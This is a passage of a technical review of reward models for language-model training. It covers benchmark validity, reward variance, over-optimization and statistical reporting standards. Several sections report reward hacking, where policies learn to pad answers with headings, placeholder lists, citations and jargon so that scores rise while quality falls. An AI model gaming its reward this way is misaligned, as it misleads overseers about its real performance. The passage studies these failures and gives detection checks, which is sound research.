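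To test whether the benchmark predicts best-of-N results, Malik and colleagues generated 16 responses per prompt with one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. They used each of 113 reward models to pick one response per prompt, and measured the quality of the picks on seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 result was 0.87.

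They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model by reinforcement learning with PPO. The policy's average score on nine tests was 54.1 before training. Results by type of reward model:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage and similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
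| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine strong reward models in the first row differed by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them performed nearly the same. The best policy, at 60.7, came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score of the nine, 55.5. In the published scores for these nine, benchmark results correlate at 0.71 with best-of-16 results but at −0.26 with policy results. The benchmark did identify reward models that were bad enough to damage the policy.

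More surprisingly, the three reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, yet they improved the policy by at most 2.3 points. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy and the other reward models belonged to the Tulu family. Both families descend from the same pretrained Llama model, so a difference in later training alone may matter. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

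The experiments covered only one policy and one alternative lineage, so the problem could be specific to that combination. The paper also reports the best checkpoint from several settings for each reward model. A team that can't choose checkpoints by test score may therefore see larger differences between policies. The paper recommends copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. For the Korean team, that means starting the reward model from the same model family as the policy.

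Benchmarks may predict policy performance even less well when preferences differ between users. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six reward models on pairs of responses that differ mainly in how well they fit one user's wishes. Scores on their benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with PPO results. They call this a strong relationship, but with six models, a rank correlation below about 0.89 is not statistically significant.

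### How widely the scores are spread

In reinforcement learning, the size of a score difference matters as well as its direction. An update makes a response more probable when its reward is above the policy's average, and a larger difference produces a larger increase. If all the policy's usual responses get nearly the same reward, the policy hardly changes.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this spread by the reward variance. For a prompt x and a policy π, it is

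V(x) = average over y from π of ( r(x, y) − r̄(x) )²

where r̄(x) is the average reward of the policy's responses to x. They prove that the time needed to raise the policy's average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is averaged over the training prompts. The same limit applies to true quality.

Suppose the policy gives four answers equally often. One reward model ranks them correctly, with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Another scores them −0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and 0.6, which reverses the middle two. The variance of the scores is 0.0125 for the first model and 0.2 for the second, which is 16 times as large. Other things being equal, the minimum training time is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so it is about 2.5 times as long with the first model.

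Multiplying all rewards by a constant changes their variance, so Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Even on that scale, a model can have low variance if it separates good responses from terrible ones but gives nearly the same reward to the responses the policy usually writes.

In their main experiment, a larger reward model stood in for human preferences. They trained five reward models with different shares of responses from the policy itself, and built a sixth that ranked every response correctly but with small differences. Four of the six:

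| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, small differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfect ranker improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated with variance at 0.83 and with accuracy on the dataset's responses at −0.51. The negative correlation is due in large part to the artificial perfect ranker, and Razin and colleagues note that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with the gain. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

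High variance alone does not make a reward model the best one for training. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model produced the largest gain in that model's own reward, but the model was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true reward. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy. In best-of-N sampling, variance makes no difference, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

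### Which mistakes do damage

Some ranking mistakes hardly affect training. If two responses both score below the policy's average, training usually makes both less probable, whichever scores higher. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) shows that a mistake can even help when a mediocre response is much more common than an excellent one. Training can then settle on the mediocre response for a long time, and scoring that response too low avoids this.

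They therefore proposed a version of accuracy that does not count a wrong ranking as an error when every rejected response scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, again judging quality with another reward model. The new measure usually predicted the policies' gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. It also requires both preference labels and samples from the policy.

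A generative judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. When each was used to train the same policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

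Lai and colleagues used a stronger language model to check the explanations that judges gave for their correct verdicts. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's explanations did not match the reference explanation, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. A judge that scores the right answer higher because it has bullet points will also reward bullet points in a wrong answer, and a policy can learn to add them. Two judges are too few to prove that this caused the collapse.

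### Rising reward and falling quality

Optimization searches for responses with high scores, so it can find rare mistakes that a random test set almost never contains. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives a small example with three possible responses (published in 2026):

| Response | Probability | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
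| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

If a test set contained random pairs of different responses, the reward model would be right on 92% of them, because nearly all would compare the good response with the fair one. But best-of-N sampling returns the bad response whenever it appears among the N samples, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98ᴺ:

| N | Chance of returning the bad response | Average reward | Average true quality |
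|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.63 | 0.54 |

The reward keeps rising slightly after N = 16, while quality falls below that of a single random response. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis in which, under other conditions, quality improves throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers.

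In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that scores rose and then fell outside the training data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using an inexpensive LLM judge's rubric-based scores as the reward. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of 1,000 medical prompts with physician-written rubrics. Both the training judge and a stronger judge from another developer scored the answers.

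Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's kept climbing to 72%. The reward on the training data did not show this decline and averaged 98% between steps 400 and 600. The decline was steeper on science questions, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600.

The stronger judge is not a perfect measure of quality either. A fixed bias would shift all its scores equally and so could not explain the decline, but its errors could change as the policy's style changes. The answers themselves also suggested that quality really fell. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. Randomly leaving out about half of the rubric's criteria at each step hardly changed the peak but reduced the later decline. Between steps 400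 and 600, the average score was 2 points higher on the medical prompts and 7 points higher on the science prompts than with the full rubric.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model became less accurate early in training while its reward rose. Its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 points. The answers had also become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

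### Checks on unlabelled Korean prompts

The Korean team can look for some of these problems before it trains the policy:

1. Sample 64 responses from the policy for each of several hundred Korean prompts, and score them with every candidate.
2. Put the candidates' scores on a common scale and compare their variance within each prompt. A candidate that gives the policy's usual responses nearly equal scores will probably train it slowly.
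3. Read the responses that each candidate would choose from 1, 4, 16 and 64 samples. If they get longer, add more citations or switch into English as N grows, reinforcement learning may strengthen the same habit.
4. Start with the prompts on which the candidates choose different responses, since even equally accurate reward models often disagree about the best one.

During training, the team can follow Yang and colleagues by testing the policy every 20 steps on held-out Korean prompts. A second reward model or judge, preferably from another model family, should also score the policy's responses to these prompts. If the second score falls while the training reward rises, the team can return to an earlier checkpoint. The team should also track response length, repeated phrases and the variety of the policy's answers.

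*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends monitoring both examples with extreme rewards and the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from the original model's. But the policy can get worse while the KL divergence stays small. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy had fallen by 17 points by step 45, when the KL divergence was still below 0.01.

None of these checks can establish that the Korean answers are getting better. Reversing every reward leaves the variance unchanged, and longer answers with more citations may be what Korean lawyers want. The second judge may also share the reward model's mistakes. If both score answers higher for using the notice period in English law, both scores could rise as the policy learns to give Korean tenants the wrong notice period.

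The team could use some of its labelling budget to have a lawyer compare answers from an earlier and a later checkpoint to the same Korean prompts, without knowing which checkpoint produced which answer. About 40 comparisons would usually be enough to identify the better checkpoint if it wins on 60% of prompts. The team could also use labels on the policy's new responses to help retrain the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes evidence that repeated retraining slows over-optimization, though each round helps less than the one before.

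## How to report a reward model gain

A training method that has no effect can appear to add two or three points if researchers try it 20 times, try plain training once, and report the best result of each. The calculations below apply directly to preference pairs, but the measured sizes of such errors come from language-model leaderboards and image models.

### A gain from nothing

Suppose 20 candidates all have a true accuracy of 65% in Korean, and researchers score each one on the same 1,000 labelled Korean pairs. Each measured accuracy has a standard error (SE) of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 1,000), or 1.5 points. Some candidates will be lucky with these particular pairs, and the researchers will pick the luckiest. On average, the highest of k measured accuracies exceeds the true value by

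m_k × SE × √(1 − ρ)

Here m_k is the average highest value among k independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.87 for 20 draws. The correlation ρ measures how far the candidates' scores rise and fall together from one sample of pairs to another. Average inflation of the best score, in points:

| Candidates tried | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
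| 5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

If the baseline gets only one try, its score isn't inflated, so the best of 20 equally good candidates beats it by 2.0 points on average when ρ is 0.5. If the baseline also gets 20 tries with the same correlation, the inflation cancels on average. Halving the inflation takes four times as many test pairs.

Researchers can estimate the inflation from d, the share of pairs on which two candidates disagree. For equally accurate candidates, the formula becomes m_k √(d / 2n), where n is the number of labelled pairs. With 20 candidates and 1,000 pairs, the inflation is 1.9 points when d is 20% and 0.7 points when d is 3%. It is smaller if one candidate is clearly better than the rest, because luck then has less influence on which one wins.

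*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) measured such correlations between fine-tuned variants of the same language model. The median correlation was between 0.42 and 0.58 in five families trained on example answers, and 0.81 in one trained with DPO. Each variant's score was the average of a mathematics benchmark and a much larger general-knowledge one. In one family, the mathematics questions made up 8.6% of the total but contributed about 91% of the score's sampling variance. Similarly, most of the noise in a reward model's average over several domains can come from the domain with the fewest pairs.

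Testing many variants and releasing only the best can raise a model's score on a public leaderboard. Yang and Chen recount that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a platform where models compete in pairs, then released the best. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), testing 20 variants this way raised the best score by about 50 points, where the average variant scored 1,200.

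Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the inflation of the top score on 14 language-model benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller sample of tasks, ranked the models on it, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all the tasks. After adjusting for sample size, they estimated inflation of between 0.09 and 3.86 points. The largest figure came from a benchmark with 81 models and only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, they estimated 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in its top score in 2025 were smaller than that.

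Scoring the winner on fresh labels is a simpler solution. When Xu and colleagues picked winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half, the first scores were on average 2.4 points too high. Their correction reduced the error to 0.7 points. Selecting with a validator also avoids the inflation, because the choice doesn't use the test labels. The inflation returns if researchers try several validators and report whichever gave the best target accuracy.

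### What error bars over seeds leave out

Suppose researchers train two methods with three seeds each and test all six reward models on the same 500 pairs. The new method scores 71.0%, 71.2% and 71.4%, and plain training scores 69.8%, 70.0% and 70.2%. The gain of 1.2 points is about seven times its standard error across seeds. But if the two methods disagree on 20% of pairs, the choice of those 500 pairs adds a standard error of 2.0 points. A different 500 pairs could easily reverse the result, and training more seeds would not reveal this because they would all be tested on the same pairs.

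Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from which questions are in the test, and prediction variance comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Wang also counts the effect of training seeds as prediction variance. Repeated runs on one fixed test measure only prediction variance. In Wang's comparisons of language models, prediction variance was usually larger than data variance, so averaging repeated answers made the comparisons much more precise. For a scalar reward model, the main source of prediction variance is the training run. A claim about one released reward model therefore needs an error margin that reflects the choice of test pairs. A claim about a training method also needs several training runs.

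The hyperparameter search adds its own luck, so researchers should repeat it too, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did.

Treating pairs that share a prompt as independent makes error margins too narrow. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related questions. The clustered error was three times the ordinary one on a reading test with many questions per passage, and 1.9 times on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages. If a team translates 500 preference pairs into three languages, only 500 of the 1,500 resulting test items are independent.

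Miller also recommends computing the standard error from the difference between two models' scores on each question. For n preference pairs, the standard error of a gain g is about √((d − g²)/n), where d is the fraction of pairs on which the models disagree. If two reward models are each about 70% accurate on 1,000 pairs and disagree on 20% of them, the standard error is 1.4 points, compared with 2.0 if their scores are treated as independent.

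An LLM judge that supplies the labels adds another source of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications because they did not account for the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. Labelling more examples made the problem worse, because the error margins shrank around an estimate that still depended on one judge and one prompt.

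### Disclosing how the model was chosen

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask researchers to provide a selection rule with every training method, label oracle results as such, and state how they limited access to the target labels. Without a limit, oracle results are meaningless, since a researcher could train on the target labels.

They limited themselves to 20 queries per method, one for each hyperparameter setting. They trained every model for a fixed number of steps and tested only the final checkpoint, so they could not use target labels to decide when to stop. The resulting scores can be too high because the choice of hyperparameters used target labels, or too low because a longer search might have found better settings. They also warn against comparing a method tuned with target labels to a baseline tuned without them.

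Saito and colleagues add that researchers should discuss the range of hyperparameters they searched, plot the validator's score against target accuracy, and publish both the search and training code. They accept using a small set of target labels to tune a method that no validator can handle, provided researchers discuss this clearly in the paper.

Ericsson and colleagues kept separate parts of the target data for adaptation, validation and testing. They also reported the share of each adaptation method's checkpoints that beat the unadapted baseline, which ranged from 14.6% to 48.4%. This share shows how much a method depends on choosing a good checkpoint.

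In tests without access to the source data, the candidates included the unadapted model as a safe option, but the validators often failed to select it. With one adaptation method, selecting by entropy gave an average accuracy of 4.8%, although a model with 56.5% was available. A report therefore needs to show the unadapted model's result separately.

### Equal tuning budgets

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose reporting how good a result researchers can expect after trying n settings. If they have tried several settings at random, they can estimate the expected best validation score from the scores they already have:

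E[best of n] = Σ_v v × ( P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ )

V is the score of a randomly drawn setting, and v takes each observed score in turn. The probabilities are the shares of observed scores at or below v and strictly below v. Suppose five settings of plain training score 64%, 65%, 65%, 66% and 67%, and five settings of an adapted method score 60%, 62%, 64%, 66% and 70%.

| Settings tried | Plain training | Adapted method |
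|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.4% | 64.4% |
| 2 | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| 5 | 66.6% | 68.5% |

The adapted method does better than plain training if a team can do five runs, but worse if it can do only one. Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern with text classifiers. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, did better than a neural network when they tried fewer than ten hyperparameter settings, but worse when they tried more.

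When one method gets more hyperparameter tries than another and wins, the extra tries may be the reason, but if the method with fewer tries wins, giving it more would not change the conclusion. Readers often cannot tell which method had more tries. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 language-processing papers from 2018 and found that 74% gave the best hyperparameters for at least some models, but only 10% gave the number of settings tried and 8% the range searched.

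The formula allows the same setting to count twice, so it gives 68.5% in the last row even though the best of the five scores was 70%. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the formula is biased and derived an unbiased alternative. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, responded by comparing three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides confidence bands for the whole curve, so researchers can check whether they have tried enough settings to tell two methods apart.

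For a new domain, the curve should show the target accuracy of the model picked by the selection rule. Researchers who hold target labels for testing can draw n candidates at random, use the validator to pick one without labels, record that model's target accuracy, and repeat this many times. Unlike a curve under oracle selection, this one may fall as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a broken model that the validator scores highly.

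Two methods compared on equal budgets may still need different settings. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) studied optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's parameters during training. New optimizers had been claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one. Against a well-tuned baseline, the advantage shrank to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. They point out that the best settings for one optimizer may be poor for another, so it is unfair to compare both using settings tuned for one. The ranking of two optimizers could also flip during training, so comparing intermediate checkpoints can mislead.

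### A reporting standard for reward models

No established standard covers reward models in a domain without labels. The recommendations above, along with the evidence on how reward models fail, suggest that a paper claiming a gain should state seven things:

1. **Target labels.** How many labelled target pairs the researchers had, who or what labelled them, and whether anyone looked at the results before the methods and settings were final.
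2. **Selection rule.** The validator, the data it used, and which checkpoints were eligible, in enough detail for another team to make the same choice.
3. **Tuning budget.** The search range and number of runs for every method. Plain training should get the same number of runs and any translated data the other methods could have used.
4. **Both kinds of selection.** Target accuracy under label-free and oracle selection, side by side, for every method including plain training.
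5. **Paired intervals.** The gain with a 95% interval that allows for pairs sharing a prompt, and the gains from repeating the whole search.
6. **Each domain separately.** The accuracies and the number of pairs in each domain, since an average can hide a loss.
7. **A downstream check.** Whether the selected reward model also picks better responses or trains a better policy, because higher pairwise accuracy does not guarantee either.

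Changes that researchers make after seeing target results also count as tries. If they adjust a method's learning rate or training length because its target accuracy was disappointing, those runs belong in the method's budget. Yang and Chen note that declaring the number of candidates does not prove that the count is complete, and suggest confirming the result on independent data.

### An example with invented numbers

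Suppose researchers compare an adapted reward model with plain training on English pairs and their Korean translations. **Every number in the next two tables is invented.**

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Target labels | 2,400 test pairs from 2,400 prompts, labelled by Korean lawyers and opened after training ended; 500 further pairs used only for oracle selection |
| Label-free selection rule | Highest accuracy on 2,000 held-out English pairs, final checkpoints only |
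| Tuning budget | 20 random settings per method |
| Repeats | Whole search run three times; the next table shows the first |

Pairwise accuracy on the Korean test pairs, where the two selected models disagree on 20% of pairs in every row:

| Selection and subject (invented) | Pairs | Plain | Adapted | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free, tenancy | 800 | 70.0% | 73.5% | +3.5 (+0.4 to +6.6) |
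| Label-free, employment | 800 | 69.0% | 71.0% | +2.0 (−1.1 to +5.1) |
| Label-free, tax | 800 | 66.0% | 65.0% | −1.0 (−4.1 to +2.1) |
| Label-free, all | 2,400 | 68.3% | 69.8% | +1.5 (−0.3 to +3.3) |
| Oracle, all | 2,400 | 70.0% | 74.0% | +4.0 (+2.2 to +5.8) |

The two repeats of the search gave label-free gains of 0.2 and 2.4 points. For the downstream check, each label-free model picked the best of 16 answers to Korean prompts. On 200 prompts where the picks differed, lawyers preferred the adapted model's pick 52% of the time, with an interval from 45% to 59%. (These numbers are invented too.)

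An author could honestly write:

> When we chose settings without Korean labels, adaptation gained 1.5 points over equally tuned plain training (95% interval −0.3 to 3.3), and two repeats gained 0.2 and 2.4 points. This does not establish an improvement. When we chose settings with 500 labelled Korean pairs, adaptation gained 4.0 points (95% interval 2.2 to 5.8).

The same results could be made to look much more impressive. Comparing the adapted model under oracle selection with the plain model under label-free selection gives a gain of 5.7 points, but most of that comes from giving only one method the labels. Reporting only tenancy would give a gain of 3.5 points with an interval that excludes zero. But even if there were no real effect in any of the three subjects, at least one interval would exclude zero about 14% of the time.

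### Whether oracle results show a method's potential

A researcher might object that label-free results can make a good training method look bad because the validator is bad. Oracle results show that the method can produce a good model, which a better validator might one day select. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept this use of oracle results, since a method that still lacks a justified selection rule may be useful for further research.

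Potential of this kind may be out of reach for a team without labels. Saito and colleagues compared two adaptation methods that label every pixel of a street scene. The scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, in percent:

| Selection by | AdaptSeg | ADVENT | ADVENT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target labels (oracle) | 40.4 | 43.6 | +3.2 |
| Soft neighborhood density | 39.5 | 40.2 | +0.7 |
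| Source error | 35.6 | 37.2 | +1.6 |
| Entropy | 39.3 | 35.6 | −3.7 |

ADVENT has more potential, but a team that selected by entropy would have done better with AdaptSeg. ADVENT was also more sensitive to its hyperparameters, so selection matters more for it.

Oracle selection favours methods whose results vary widely, even when its labels are perfect. Suppose two methods have the same average true accuracy of 65% over their settings, with standard deviations of 1 and 3 points. The best of 20 settings will average 66.9% for the first method and 70.6% for the second. The second method's lead of 3.7 points is real, but a team that picks a setting at random gains nothing from it, and a team with a poor validator could do worse than random.

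An oracle result can be useful in practice if researchers present it as what a few labels make possible. They would state how many labelled target pairs they used for selection, and use the same pairs to select the plainly trained model. They should also test further training a plain model on those pairs, since that may be a better use of them. In the invented example, the Korean team could then use the 4.0-point gain as an estimate of what adaptation might add if they paid a lawyer to label 500 pairs.
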